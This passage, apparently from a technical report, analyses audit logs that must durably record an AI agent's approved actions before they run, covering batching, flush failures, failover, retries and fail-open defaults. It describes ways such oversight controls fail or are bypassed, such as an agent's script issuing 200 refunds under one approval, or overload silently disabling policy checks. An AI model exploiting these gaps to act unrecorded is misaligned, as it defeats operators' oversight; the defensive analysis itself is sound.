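| 4 | No | No |
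| 5 | Yes | No, it has to wait for record 4 |

The last record of the durable prefix is

$$D = \max\{\,n : \text{records } 1, 2, \dots, n \text{ are all durable}\,\}$$

so *D* is 3 here, although four records are durable. When record 4 arrives, *D* jumps to 5 and both remaining refunds can go out.

Record 5 has to wait because the machine could crash after the decision point releases the fifth refund but while record 4 is still missing from the log. Johnson and colleagues explain that recovery has to stop at the first gap, so anything beyond it is lost. The recovered log would end at record 3, with no record of the fifth refund. When Beshane's prototype restarts, it checks the log's numbering and rejects the log if there is a gap.

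If a recovery program kept record 5 because it was on the disk, a verifier couldn't confirm where it belongs, since its hash depends on the hash of record 4, which is missing. An auditor also couldn't tell whether a crash had prevented a missing record from being written or somebody had deleted it. Waiting for record 4 avoids both problems.

BTRLog, the cloud logging service by Kuschewski and colleagues, applies the same rule across a network. Its writer can have several records in progress at once but acknowledges them only in order. BTRLog also limits how far ahead the writer can send. With a window of 64, for example, the writer couldn't send record 100 until record 36 was stored on enough machines.

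If a new writer takes over after a failure, it finds the longest unbroken run of records it can recover. It keeps a record in that run even if only one machine has a copy, because the old writer may already have acknowledged it. This is the safer choice for an audit log because it may keep a record of an action that never ran but doesn't drop the record of one that did.

### When separate chains remove the wait

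If records 4 and 5 belong to different tenants, and each tenant has its own chain, the fifth refund can go out immediately because recovering one chain doesn't require anything from the other.

Each chain must have its own numbering and hashes. Separate files are not enough if they share one sequence of numbers, as they do in Beshane's prototype.

The decisions must also be independent. Suppose one chain records a manager's approval and another records the payment it permits. If only the payment's record is durable, a crash could leave a payment that refers to a missing approval. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat a transaction as committed only when its own records are durable and everything it depends on is committed. The decision point would have to hold the payment until both records were durable.

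Tracking every dependency exactly takes space. With 100 workers, one method that Nguyen and colleagues considered would add at least 800 bytes to each record. LeanStore instead gives transactions numbers that respect their order, and acknowledges a transaction only when every worker's log is durable up to its number. This takes less space but can cause needless waiting. If one worker goes idle after transaction 20, transactions 30 and 50 on other workers can't be acknowledged even when they are durable. Nguyen and colleagues solve this by giving the idle worker an empty "barrier" transaction with a higher number. An audit log that used one such order for all its tenants would need something similar, or a quiet tenant could delay acknowledgments for a busy one.

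For a single large tenant, Shaw suggests splitting the chain into several and periodically joining them under a Merkle root. Each chain could then grow independently, but the verifier would be more complicated, and Shaw hasn't measured the gain. An auditor would also lose the order of events across chains, except where one record refers to another. *The FuzzyLog* describes a similar trade-off in a shared log that keeps only a partial order. Its throughput grows in proportion to its size, and applications can accept weaker consistency in return.

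### Storing a record before deciding its place

Logs with many writers normally copy a record to several machines and decide its position among everyone else's records before acknowledging it. Luo, Bhat and colleagues (2024) observe in *LazyLog* that many applications need the order only when somebody reads the log, which usually happens later. LazyLog therefore acknowledges a record once it is durable and settles its position before anyone reads it.

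This saves trips across the network. Kuschewski and colleagues count six sequential messages per record in Corfu, an earlier shared log, and four in systems where a leader orders the records and then copies them. LazyLog needs two, a request and a reply. Kuschewski and colleagues measured a round trip of about 0.04 ms within one availability zone, so the network part of the wait would be 0.12 ms for Corfu, 0.08 ms for a leader-based log and 0.04 ms for LazyLog (calculated).

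BTRLog also needs only two messages, but it doesn't postpone the ordering. It allows one writer per log, and that writer numbers the records itself, so it doesn't have to consult another machine. Its best median time was 0.070 ms, compared with 0.262 ms for Apache BookKeeper, an older log with the same message pattern. At a million records a second, close to the limit of its drives, BTRLog took 0.188 ms.

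#### Does an audit record need a position before its action runs?

The basic rule doesn't require a record to have a log position before the agent acts, because an operation id is enough to match the record to its action. The record only needs to be guaranteed a position later. In LazyLog, the record is already safely stored and only its position is undecided, whereas with the signed promise in Certificate Transparency, the log may not yet have stored the certificate.

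Kuschewski and colleagues reject this approach for databases that recover with ARIES, which needs log sequence numbers at commit. Their objection is weaker here because a payment provider's ledger doesn't contain those numbers.

Three common features of audit systems do require an earlier position, however:

- A hash chain like Oathpost's can't compute a record's hash until it knows which record comes before. A log could store the record first and add it to the chain afterwards, but until then an insider could remove it without breaking the chain.
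- Some receipts state the record's number, as Sunlight's timestamp does.
- Some decisions depend on earlier ones. If two agents each ask to spend 300 dollars from a budget of 500, something has to decide which request came first.

The last case needs an order between the two decisions, which a shared budget counter could provide without ordering the whole log. So a system could answer faster by assigning log positions later, if it gave up numbered receipts and accepted that the newest records would briefly be outside the chain. On Oathpost's laptop, where a database round trip takes 1.11 ms, saving 0.04 to 0.08 ms would hardly justify those drawbacks.

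*Low End-to-End Latency atop a Speculative Shared Log with Fix-Ante Ordering*, by Bhat, Hong and colleagues, describes a log that delivers records to readers in a predicted order before the final order is settled. A program that monitors agents could start analyzing the records early, but it would have to wait for the order to be confirmed before blocking or releasing anything based on that analysis.

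### One agent's timeline

The policy check for a refund has to finish before the refund's own record is flushed, because the record must contain the verdict, but the check can overlap with the flush of another action's record. While the refund's record is being flushed, the system can prepare the refund, for example by building the request to the payment provider and opening a connection, as long as it doesn't send any request to move money. The agent's model can also draft the email telling the customer about the refund.

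The timeline below uses Shaw's times for Oathpost at light load and treats all work outside the append as if it came first. It assumes the payment provider takes 200 ms and the model takes 1,000 ms to draft the email.

| Time | Decision point | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Starts checking the refund | Prepares the payment and starts drafting the email |
| 15.7 ms | Starts appending the record | Still drafting |
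| about 26.1 ms | Starts the flush | Still drafting |
| 28.6 ms | Returns ALLOW | Sends the refund, still drafting |
| 228.6 ms | | Learns that the refund succeeded |
| 1,000 ms | Receives the request to send the email | Finishes the draft |

If the agent did these steps one after another, it would finish the draft at 1,228.6 ms. Overlapping them saves 228.6 ms, but 200 ms of that comes from drafting while the payment provider works, and another 26.1 ms from drafting during the checks and the rest of the append. Only about 2.5 ms comes from drafting during the flush, which is 0.2% of the 1,228.6 ms (calculated).

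Drafting the email early also risks wasting a paid model call, because the agent has to discard the email if the decision point refuses the refund.

Pipelining the flush makes almost no difference for a single agent that calls a model between steps. It would matter more for an agent that runs many short scripted steps without calling a model, or one whose log writes must wait for a copy to reach another region.

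### Four agents' timeline

The gain is larger when several agents share a log. Suppose agents A, B, C and D pass their policy checks at the same moment, appending a record to the log takes 1 ms, and flushing takes 4 ms. The table shows when each agent could act.

| Agent | Lock held during the flush | Lock released, shared flushes | Lock released, several flushes at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 ms | 5 ms | 5 ms |
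| B | 10 ms | 9 ms | 6 ms |
| C | 15 ms | 9 ms | 7 ms |
| D | 20 ms | 9 ms | 8 ms |

If the log holds its lock during each flush, each agent waits for all the earlier flushes. If the log releases the lock after the append, records B, C and D collect during A's flush and share the next one. With storage that can handle several writes at once, each record starts its own flush as soon as it is in the log. Nguyen and colleagues found that their drive barely slowed down with 16 threads writing 4 KB blocks at the same time.

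Under a steady load, holding the lock would limit this log to 200 records a second. Either of the other methods could reach 1,000, where appending becomes the limit (calculated). In all three columns, each agent waits until its record is durable before acting.

The last column also shows where the durable prefix matters. If B's flush stalled and finished only at 12 ms, C and D would also have to wait until then, although their own records were durable at 7 and 8 ms. If each agent had its own chain and their decisions did not depend on each other, only B would wait.

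### Running harmless actions early

Letting an action run during its own flush, if it only reads data or if somebody can undo it, may save little time. Many tool calls are reads, so suppose an agent makes 50 calls and 45 of them are reads. On Beshane's disk, not waiting for those 45 flushes would save about 185 ms (calculated). If the agent also makes 50 model calls of one second each, that saving is less than 0.4% of the task. The log's maximum throughput wouldn't increase either, because the log still has to store all 50 records.

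A read can do harm on its own. If an agent reads customer records before the audit record is safely stored, and the log's machine then crashes, the agent still has the data and there may be no record of who allowed the read. Nobody can undo the disclosure to the agent's provider or anyone else who received the data.

A safer version runs the query early but holds back the result until the record is durable, much as Nightingale and colleagues' file system held back a program's output. If the query takes 20 ms and the flush 4 ms, the agent waits 20 ms instead of 24. This works for a database that the same organisation controls, but not for a search on another company's website, because the search terms may be confidential and the other company receives them straight away.

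Reversible actions have a different problem, which is that their effects can spread before they are reversed. If an agent lowers a price in an online shop and the system restores it 4 ms later, a customer may already have bought something, or another program may have copied the price. A crash can make the interval much longer, because it destroys the record that somebody would need to find the change and undo it. Early execution relies on reversing the action in this case, which is also when reversing it is hardest.

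Isolating early writes is better than relying on undoing them. *AgileLog* (Bhat, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared log in which each agent can work on a fork, a private copy that takes few resources to create. The agent's writes stay on the fork, hidden from programs that read the main log. Once a person or a reviewing agent has validated the writes, the system can promote the fork, which adds them to the main log. An early write to a fork can be discarded without anyone having acted on it, so only promotion must wait for a durable audit record. However, a fork can keep receiving new production data from the main log, so it isolates the agent's writes but not its reads.

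If a system does let some actions run early, its guarantee is narrower. Let *E* be the set of actions it allows to run before their records are durable. The rule becomes

$$\text{ran}(a) \;\land\; a \notin E \implies \text{a durable record approving } a \text{ existed before } a \text{ began}$$

For an action in *E*, a missing record no longer shows that the action didn't run. An auditor who doesn't know what is in *E* can't draw that conclusion about any action. The rule also depends on classifying tools correctly, but a tool that looks read-only may mark a message as read or use up a one-time link. An operator who accepts this for low-risk tools should publish the list and durably record each change to it before the change takes effect.

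## How batching can break the guarantee

Group commit and pipelining keep the guarantee only if no action starts until its record is in the durable prefix of the log. Batching itself can cause three faults. The log may acknowledge a record when it joins a batch instead of when the batch is on disk, a crash may leave a batch half written, and a designer may let one record stand for many actions. Failed flushes, lagging copies, late acknowledgments and duplicate records also occur in logs that flush every record separately, but batching lets each one affect dozens of records at once.

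### Answering before the flush

The easiest way to make a batched log faster is to confirm each record as soon as it joins the batch, before the batch is written to disk. PostgreSQL's asynchronous commit works this way. A crash before the write can erase the records of actions that agents have already taken, such as issuing refunds.

Chain verification doesn't detect the missing tail. The crash leaves the database as if the lost transactions had been cancelled cleanly, according to *synchronous_commit*, a reference page from EDB, a company that supports PostgreSQL. That is convenient for ordinary data, but it means a verifier has no trace of the loss to find.

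A default setting can introduce the fault. In WiredTiger, the storage engine behind MongoDB, commits return by default once their log records are in the program's memory, as WiredTiger's *Commit-level durability* explains. Another setting passes the records to the operating system without flushing them to disk, so they survive a program crash but probably not a machine crash. An audit log built on WiredTiger would need the strictest setting, which makes each commit wait until its own log records and all earlier ones are on disk.

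### Shaw's fault experiment

Oathpost waits for the flush, and Shaw tested whether it ever returned a decision without a record. In each run, clients sent 30 requests a second for 75 seconds. Shaw introduced a fault after 20 seconds and usually removed it 20 seconds later. There were 13 types of fault:

- PostgreSQL stopped in an orderly way, killed or frozen
- the network to PostgreSQL cut and then restored, cut and then reset, or slowed by 50 or 250 ms in each direction
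- the storage for audit records full
- the decision point killed three times in one run
- the policy engine killed or frozen
- Redis, which holds the call counters, killed or frozen

The test included five runs of each fault case and five runs without a fault, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests. Clients received a decision for 125,112 requests, an error for 29,166 and no answer for 1,668. Every returned decision was in the chain. No chain contained the same request twice or a record without a matching request, and all 70 chains passed verification.

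Valid chains alone couldn't have established this, so Shaw built a checker that compares the chain with the answers the client received. The client gave every request a unique operation id and logged the answer. After each run, Shaw killed the decision point so that it couldn't write anything more, read the chain directly from the database and matched its records to the client's log by operation id. The matching doesn't use timestamps, so the result doesn't depend on clocks.

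Because a checker that never finds a lost decision might be broken, Shaw repeated the PostgreSQL crash with asynchronous commit switched on. In five runs, the checker found 7 decisions that clients had received but the database had lost, at least one in every run. The decision point had returned them between 2 ms before and 75 ms after Shaw issued the kill command. All five chains still verified even though these decisions were missing.

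Only seven decisions were lost because the load was light. The average loss of 1.4 decisions per run equals about 47 ms of traffic at 30 requests a second (calculated). At 15,600 records a second, the estimate for Beshane's prototype with batches of 64, a log would receive about 730 records in 47 ms (calculated).

#### What zero violations does not prove

Zero losses in 125,112 decisions looks like stronger evidence than it is. Shaw points out that records are at risk mainly in the few hundred milliseconds around the start or end of a fault, and that there were only five faults of most types. If one type of crash lost a record 45% of the time, there would still be about a 5% chance that five crashes lost nothing (calculated). The comparison with asynchronous commit is more informative, because the same crash caused a loss in all five asynchronous runs and in none of the durable ones.

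The experiment also has gaps that matter for batching. Oathpost never shares a flush between two records of the same chain, so the experiment doesn't test group commit within a chain. The deliberately weakened setup tested only the check for missing decisions, not the checks for duplicates or records without a request. Shaw wrote both the system and the checker.

Shaw killed processes but never cut the power, so a log that handed its records to the operating system and never flushed them could pass thousands of these tests. Shaw mentions that the developers of another agent audit log, Tracekit, gave a similar warning after they killed processes 30 times in each mode and lost nothing.

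Cutting the power is a better test. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Reliable Writes* recommends it and notes that a failure is always conclusive, though unsafe writes can still pass. Anyone who adds group commit to an audit log could combine this test with Shaw's method by keeping the clients' notes on another machine and including a version known to lose records.

### When a flush fails

A flush can return an error, for example because the disk couldn't write one block. On Linux, retrying the flush can then return success even though data was lost.

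The operating system keeps recently written data in memory pages, which it marks as dirty until it has written them to disk. A flush writes the dirty pages. *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?* (Rebello, Patel and colleagues, 2020) tested three Linux file systems, ext4, XFS and Btrfs, by making single writes fail. All three marked the page as clean despite the failure, so a second flush had nothing to write and reported success.

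PostgreSQL had this problem for 20 years. It periodically copies logged changes into its data files, flushes those files and discards the part of the log it no longer needs. If the flush failed and a retry falsely reported success, PostgreSQL discarded the only good copy of those changes. An audit record could therefore have been durable when the agent acted and been lost later. The write-ahead log was at less risk, because PostgreSQL already stopped the server after a failed flush of the log. The 2018 fix extended that behaviour to the data files.

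The developers also applied the fix to older versions, back to 9.4. Administrators can restore the retries by turning on data_sync_retry, which is off by default, as PostgreSQL's *Error Handling* describes. That makes sense on systems such as FreeBSD, which keeps the page dirty so that a second flush tries the write again. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Fsync Errors* lists these differences and notes that Linux kernels before 4.13 could lose the error altogether.

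Rebello and colleagues then tested five databases and storage libraries against simulated versions of these failures. Redis reported success to the client without checking whether the flush had succeeded. An audit log stored in that version of Redis would have broken the guarantee even with a flush after every record.

In one mode of ext4, which writes data to a journal before its final location, the first flush reported success and the next flush reported the first one's error. With group commit, callers in one batch could be told that their flush had succeeded, and callers in the next batch would receive the first batch's error.

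A post on the OpenLDAP mailing list objects to some of these tests, mainly those of the storage library LMDB, arguing that they simulate failures that can't happen there. The objection doesn't affect the finding about retries, which the PostgreSQL wiki also reports for Linux.

#### What the chain check finds

If the writer ignores a failed flush and keeps appending, the file can have a bad block in the middle. On ext4 and XFS the block still holds whatever was on the disk before, and on Btrfs the file has a hole. Chain verification would normally detect either problem, because the records after the bad block no longer connect to those before it.

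But the operating system may still have the correct page in memory. On ext4 and XFS, a program that reads the file gets the correct contents until the page leaves memory, and the old contents after that. A verifier running on the same machine as the log could therefore pass a log that is already damaged on disk. If the bad block is the last one in the file, the damage looks like a missing tail, and the chain check may never find it.

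#### Why the writer should stop

When a flush of 64 records fails, the leader can't determine which of them reached the disk, so all 64 callers must get an error, along with any callers whose records come later in the chain. If the writer retries and gets a false success, it could release 64 refunds whose records are missing.

Beshane's prototype avoids this by stopping, which also prevents gaps in the record numbers. Suppose a batched log numbered a batch 101 to 164, failed to flush it, and then started the next batch at 165. No agent would have acted on the missing records, but the gap would look like a deletion.

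Restarting the program isn't always enough. After a restart, PostgreSQL, LevelDB and SQLite could read a log entry from the operating system's memory and accept it, even though the copy on disk was damaged and the caller had received an error. In an audit log, the reappearing record is fairly harmless on its own, since it describes an approved action that never ran. But the log would attach new records to it, and if the power then failed, there would be a gap just before records whose callers had already received responses.

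Rebello and colleagues advise that programs recover only from what is on the disk. An audit logger could do this by bypassing the operating system's cache when it reads the file, or by restarting the whole machine. In the tests, PostgreSQL avoided the reappearing entries when it wrote its log in a mode that bypasses the cache.

Stopping doesn't have to cause a long outage if the disk still works. Beshane's prototype took 0.67 seconds to open and check a log of 100,000 records. Oathpost, which keeps its log in PostgreSQL, typically resumed within about a second of Shaw removing a fault, and within five seconds at worst.

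#### A failed flush after the action

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested what happens when an agent system can't store the record it writes after an action. Xu replayed 96 saved model responses through the system and injected faults as it acted on a small test database. The system wrote its evidence after the action and did not mark an action as finished without it. In 75 of 100 trials with a storage error, the action stayed unresolved, including every trial in which flushing the file or its directory failed.

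If outcome records share flushes, one such error could leave a whole batch of completed refunds marked as unfinished. The approvals would still be in the log, so audit-before-execute would hold, but somebody would have to check each refund in the batch with the payment provider.

### Disks that confirm too early

A drive that confirms a flush while the data is still in its write cache can lose that data in a power cut, even if the log waits for the flush before confirming the write to its callers. If the drive stored the older data first, the remaining chain is too short but still passes verification. If it stored the data in a different order, the chain may have a gap, which verification catches.

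PostgreSQL's manual warns that many solid-state drives don't carry out flush commands by default. It advises against disk controllers whose write cache has no battery, and recommends turning off a drive's write cache if the drive can't guarantee that it will save the data before it shuts down. A copy on a second machine with its own power supply would also help.

Batching puts more records through the cache each second and can make this fault harder to spot, although it isn't the cause. Thousands of log flushes a second on a cheap drive are suspicious, but thousands of records a second could simply mean that group commit is working.

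### Half-written batches

If the power fails while the leader is writing a batch of 64 records, the missing ones may be in the middle, because storage systems can write blocks out of order. For example, records 1 to 20 and 41 to 64 may be there while 21 to 40 are missing. The rule still holds, since no caller has an answer yet, but the outcome depends on how the recovery program treats the surviving records.

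If a log flushes every record before it starts the next, a power cut can leave only the last record incomplete. Beshane's recovery program relies on this: it cuts off an incomplete final record, but refuses to open the log if a complete record is damaged or a number is missing. If the prototype used group commit with the same recovery program, an ordinary power cut could make the program reject a log in which every acknowledged record was intact.

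A program that repairs the log by cutting it at the first gap, wherever it is, can delete good records. If a disk error had damaged record 500 in a log of 10,000, the program would also delete the 9,500 good records after it. The remaining 499 would form a valid chain, so verification would no longer detect the damage.

A safer design marks the end of each batch with a record count and a checksum. If the leader waits until each batch is durable before writing the next, only the last batch can be incomplete after a crash. The recovery program may discard that batch or keep the records before the first missing or damaged one. If it finds damage anywhere else, it should stop and alert an operator.

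When several batches are in progress at once, more than one may be incomplete. Each batch could then also include the number of the last record that was durable when the leader wrote that batch, and recovery would never cut at or before that number.

If the last batch is damaged, the log can't show whether the power failed before the batch's callers got their answers or the disk damaged the batch afterwards. Telling these apart requires evidence from outside the log, such as the clients' notes or the signed receipts that Beshane's prototype issues.

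A database transaction prevents half-written batches, because either all of its records become permanent or none do. But one bad record, such as one too large for its column, cancels the whole batch.

### Failover to a copy that lags

Arslan's failover drill lost one acknowledged write in 40 because the primary had acknowledged it before its follower had the record. This was one drill on one computer, so 1 in 40 isn't a general failure rate.

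The lost record may be impossible to find afterwards. Suppose it was record 40. The promoted follower has records 1 to 39, so it gives the number 40 to the next request, and the chain continues without a gap. If somebody later repairs the old primary, there will be two valid chains that agree up to record 39 and then differ. An auditor who has only the new chain would need the client's receipt for the old record 40 to discover the problem.

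Batching makes the loss larger if the primary sends records to the follower a batch at a time. With batches of 64, a follower that is one batch behind could be missing the records of 64 refunds.

The fix is to answer only after the follower has also stored the record. *CheckSync* (2022), a system that keeps a standby copy of a running program, offers this as an option. It normally saves the program's state at intervals, so a client can be told that a change succeeded before a failure erases it. In synchronous mode, the program waits at points the developer has marked until its state is safely stored, which slows it down.

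PostgreSQL may wait only for the local disk even when its settings appear to require waiting for another machine. According to its manual, this happens when synchronous_commit is set to a value such as remote_apply or remote_write but the administrator hasn't also listed which standby servers to wait for.

With group commit, the repair reduces throughput less because the whole batch shares the wait. Suppose the primary sends each batch to a follower in another zone while flushing it locally, the follower's disk takes the same 4.1 ms as Beshane's, and the network adds 0.5 ms. Batches of 64 would then allow about 13,900 records a second, compared with 15,600 without the follower (calculated).

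### Answers that arrive too late

A decision can be safely in the log and still reach the caller too late. If Oathpost's client library gets no answer within two seconds, it either refuses the call (fail-closed) or lets it run anyway (fail-open), depending on how the operator configured the agent's role.

Of the 4,548 late decisions in Shaw's experiment, the two Redis faults produced 2,182, because each operation waited one second for Redis before giving up. Killing the decision point produced 833, and faults in PostgreSQL or the network to it produced the remaining 1,533. In some of these database cases, the request waited for a connection during the outage, and the decision point approved and recorded it seconds after the caller had given up.

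Of the 287 requests that got no answer but did get a record, 205 came from the slowed database. Another 76 occurred when PostgreSQL was frozen or cut off and then came back, and the transactions that had been waiting completed. PostgreSQL has its own time limits for such cases, but a frozen server can't enforce them.

For a fail-closed role, these records are misleading but not dangerous, since they show an ALLOW for a call that didn't run. A fail-open role can leave two records for the same call. When the client gives up, it runs the call and writes a gap marker, a local record that an action ran without a decision, but the decision point may also record a decision. Shaw counted 65 such double records in a separate test that used the real client library while Redis was down. Adding the calls with a decision to the calls without one would count those 65 twice.

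That test covered 17,810 calls, and Shaw killed PostgreSQL, the decision point or Redis in most runs. Every executed call by a fail-closed role had exactly one recorded ALLOW.

#### When a batch outlasts the deadline

In the worst case, group commit makes a request wait for the batch timer and two flushes. To be sure of an answer in time, a caller therefore needs

$$t_{\text{check}} + t_{\text{timer}} + 2\,t_{\text{flush}} < t_{\text{deadline}}$$

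where $t_{\text{check}}$ is the time for everything else the decision point does. With Oathpost's 15.7 ms of other work, a 2 ms timer and 4.1 ms flushes, the left side is about 26 ms (calculated), far below two seconds. Ordinary group commit is therefore unlikely to cause late answers on a healthy system.

Long batches can delay a response past the caller's deadline. Sunlight, a certificate log that collects records for a second at a time, takes up to 1.5 seconds to respond. The overloaded flushing thread in LeanStore took 1.8 seconds on average, so many callers with a two-second deadline would have timed out.

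A stalled disk is worse. despairlabs' *Why fsync() on OpenZFS can't fail, and what happens when it does* (2024) describes a file system that waits seconds, hours or forever for a broken disk to return instead of reporting an error. Every caller in the batch would reach its deadline. If the disk then recovered, the whole batch would become durable at once, recording approvals that no caller was still waiting for.

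Shaw proposes that the client send its deadline with the request, so that the decision point can refuse the request and record nothing if the deadline passes before the record is committed. In a batched log, the leader could remove requests that have expired, or are likely to expire during the flush, just before it numbers the batch. A stall in the flush would still produce late answers, because the leader can't take back records it has already sent to the disk.

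Shaw also suggests linking each gap marker to the decision the client gave up on, so an auditor can count the call once. The version Shaw tested included neither repair.

### Retries and duplicate records

A caller that gets an error often tries again. If the first attempt was recorded despite the error, the retry can add a second record for the same call. Both records have correct numbers and hashes, so the chain verifies, but an auditor finds two approvals for one refund. A budget calculated from the log would count the 450 dollars twice.

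The idempotency key that Oathpost's client library reuses normally prevents this, but Shaw found a flaw by reading the code. The decision point commits the audit record, then uses a separate transaction to mark the key as used. If an error occurs between these two steps, the decision point releases the key, and a retry counts as a new request.

In the 70 runs, the decision point refused but still recorded only one request, which came just as Shaw killed PostgreSQL. A retry could have created a duplicate, but the test client never retried. The finding that no request was in the chain twice is therefore weak evidence about retries.

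With group commit, a single lost confirmation could affect every caller in the batch. In a batch of 64, all the records would be durable but every caller would get an error, and their retries could add 64 duplicates.

Shaw proposes fixing this by marking the key as used in the same transaction as the audit record, so that the database stores both or neither. Shaw hasn't tested this. The fix needs one more database statement while the lock is held. If that takes another round trip of 1.11 ms, the ceiling for one chain would fall from 77 to about 71 records a second (calculated).

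Beshane's prototype handles retries similarly, using the request identifier stored in each record. It returns the original decision for a repeated request and rejects a request that reuses an identifier with different contents. It looks up the identifier again after taking the lock, so two identical requests that arrive together produce only one record. A batched log would have to search the current batch as well as the durable records, since the first attempt might still be waiting for its flush. It would also have to withhold the retry's answer until that flush succeeded.

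#### Duplicate actions

Xu also tested what happened when an action succeeded but its response was lost or arrived late. Three simpler versions of the system repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. The full version used a stable key that the test database recognised, and never repeated the action.

Xu then turned off the step that checks with the outside system after a failure. The keys still prevented every duplicate, but the system couldn't determine whether any of the actions had happened. After a batch of errors, an audit log needs that check as well as the keys. Xu's trials reused only 24 invented cases, and the test database was built to honour the keys, so the rates don't predict results with real services.

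### One record for many actions

Group commit writes several records in one flush. A designer can save even more by using one record for several actions, and this often happens unintentionally when an agent runs a script. For example, an agent might ask to run a program that refunds every customer on a list. The decision point approves one tool call and stores one record, and the program then sends 200 refunds.

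The log holds a durable record written before the payments began. But if that record contains only the program's text and the name of the list, it doesn't identify any of the 200 payments. Somebody may have added a customer to the list after the approval. If the program crashes partway through, nobody can tell from the log which customers have been paid. Chain verification still passes, because no record is missing or altered.

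One record can properly cover many actions if it lists each one exactly. For the refunds, it would list each customer, amount and idempotency key, and the program could send only the refunds on the list. The 200 approvals would then need one flush. Recovery can check each listed payment with the provider, though each refund still needs its own recorded outcome.

This works only if all the actions are known in advance. If each step depends on the previous step's result, the program has to wait for a new record to be written before every outside action. On Beshane's disk, 200 such waits would take about 0.8 seconds (calculated), probably much less than the payments themselves would take.

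The script must also have no way to bypass the control. A check on the call that starts a program doesn't automatically cover what the program does next. *guardscope* (2026), a tool that measures which of an agent's actions a control checks, finds that most deployed systems use the designs with the narrowest coverage.

*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system for catching the separate effects. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and controls every route out. Each route has its own kind of record, and when the agent's changed files leave the virtual machine, the system records a decision for each file. If it can't store important records, it writes another record stating how many it lost and why.

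Even this doesn't separate every action. If the payment provider accepts a list of 200 refunds in one web request, only one message leaves the machine, and the control would have to read that message to find the individual refunds.

### Faults and the invariants they violate

An invariant is a condition that should hold at all times, whatever fails.

| Fault | Role of batching | Invariant violated | Does chain verification notice? | Repair |
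|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering before the flush | Causes it | Every answered request has a durable record | No | Answer only after the flush succeeds |
| Retrying a failed flush | Enlarges it | Records marked durable are on the disk | Only if later records survive and the verifier reads the disk | Stop, then recover from the disk |
| Disk that confirms too early | Enlarges it | Records marked durable survive a power cut | Only if it leaves a gap | Protected drives, or a copy on a second machine |
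| Half-written batch | Causes it | The log is an unbroken sequence | Yes, unless recovery has cut the log | Batch checksums, and never cutting acknowledged records |
| Failover to a lagging copy | Enlarges it | Every answered request keeps its record after a failover | No | Wait for the follower before answering |
| Late answer | Enlarges it | A recorded ALLOW reaches the caller before the deadline | No | Send the deadline with the request (untested) |
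| Retry after a lost confirmation | Enlarges it | Each request has at most one record | No | Store the key in the same transaction as the record (untested in Oathpost) |
| One record for many actions | Causes it | Every action has a record that approves exactly that action | No | List every action, or check each one separately |

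## What systems do when the record cannot be written

Most repairs for these faults make the decision point return an error when it can't store a record. The software around the agent then has to decide what happens to the refund.

| Response | What happens to the refund | What an auditor finds later |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the action (fail-closed) | It waits until the log is working again | Normally no refund and no approval |
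| Run it and write a gap marker (fail-open) | It goes out | A local note that it ran without a decision |
| Run it and drop the record (fail-open) | It goes out | Nothing |
| Stop the whole service | It waits, and so does everything else | A log that ends when the service stopped |

Refusing the action and stopping the service both preserve audit-before-execute. A gap marker guarantees less. Oathpost's client library flushes the marker to disk before it runs the call, so every call that ran should have left either a decision record or a marker. The marker shows that the refund went out, but not that anyone approved it.

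In Oathpost, a fail-open role also loses the policy check. The decision point returns an error whenever it can't store its decision, even if it has already evaluated the policy, so the client has no verdict to follow. A refund the policy forbids would go out during a database outage. A decision point could instead return the verdict with a warning that the record isn't durable, much like Beshane's buffered receipts. The client could then obey the verdict and copy it into the gap marker.

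### Defaults in established systems

Kubernetes, which runs software containers across many machines, has three modes for logging the requests its central server receives. In batch mode, it queues the record and carries on. In blocking mode, it tries to write the record before responding, but a failed write doesn't cancel the request. In blocking-strict mode, the request fails if Kubernetes can't record its arrival.

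HashiCorp's Vault, which stores passwords and encryption keys, is stricter. Once an operator turns on auditing, at least one audit destination must record a request before Vault completes it. If the only destination hangs, Vault stops answering requests, so configuring two is safer.

Microsoft's SQL Server has separate settings for delay and failure. QUEUE_DELAY sets how many milliseconds may pass before the server has to process an audit record, and a value of zero makes it process each one immediately. If the server cannot write a record, ON_FAILURE determines whether it continues, rejects the audited operation or shuts down.

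| System | Default when it can't write a record | Stricter options |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, logging to a file | The request continues (blocking mode) | Blocking-strict |
| Kubernetes, sending records to another service | It queues up to 10,000 records, then drops more | Blocking-strict |
| Vault, with auditing on | It refuses the request if no destination can record it | Already strict |
| SQL Server Audit | The operation continues, and records may wait up to 1,000 ms | Reject the operation, or shut down |

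Vault's strictness is justifiable because each request may hand out a password. Microsoft left administrators of SQL Server, a general-purpose database, to decide whether they need the same strictness. An agent that issues refunds is closer to Vault, but many of its calls are ordinary lookups.

### Full queues

A queue in memory only postpones the choice. If nothing can leave the queue, it fills after

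$$t = \frac{Q}{r}$$

where *Q* is the number of records it can hold and *r* is the number that arrive per second. OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring software, has a batch exporter that holds 2,048 entries by default. At 100 entries a second, it would fill in about 20 seconds, and Kubernetes's queue of 10,000 would fill in 100 seconds (calculated).

When the queue is full, OpenTelemetry's exporter drops new entries, whereas Open Policy Agent drops the oldest. After a long outage, OpenTelemetry's log lacks the end of the incident and Open Policy Agent's lacks the beginning. If the process crashes, both lose everything still in the queue.

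Lost audit records may go unnoticed. Shaw cites a language-model gateway, built on the Envoy proxy, whose first asynchronous audit queue silently lost data in production. Numbering each record before it enters the queue would help reveal such losses, because a dropped record would leave a gap in the numbers unless it was the last one.

Oathpost limits waiting requests instead of waiting records, and each copy of the decision point admits up to 64 requests at once. It rejects any further request immediately and records nothing, so the client can't tell the rejection from an outage. The client may retry up to twice, after which the call runs unchecked if the role is fail-open. In Shaw's load tests, rejections began at about 80 requests a second, so heavy traffic alone could cause a tenant with fail-open roles to lose its policy checks.

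### Agent products and hooks

Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* describes the audit log of Agent Mesh, a product for running agents that can delegate work to each other. Auditing is on by default. If an operator turns it off, Agent Mesh still enforces its access rules but records nothing. When auditing is on, the product records a tool's execution after the tool has returned.

Agent Mesh also records the earlier decision to allow or refuse the tool, but it logs approvals at the debug level and refusals as warnings. Audit records share the ordinary log and its threshold, so a component that omits debug messages would presumably keep the refusals and lose the approvals. That is reasonable for spotting trouble, but showing who authorized a refund requires the approvals. Audit records are numbered, so a missing one could leave a visible gap.

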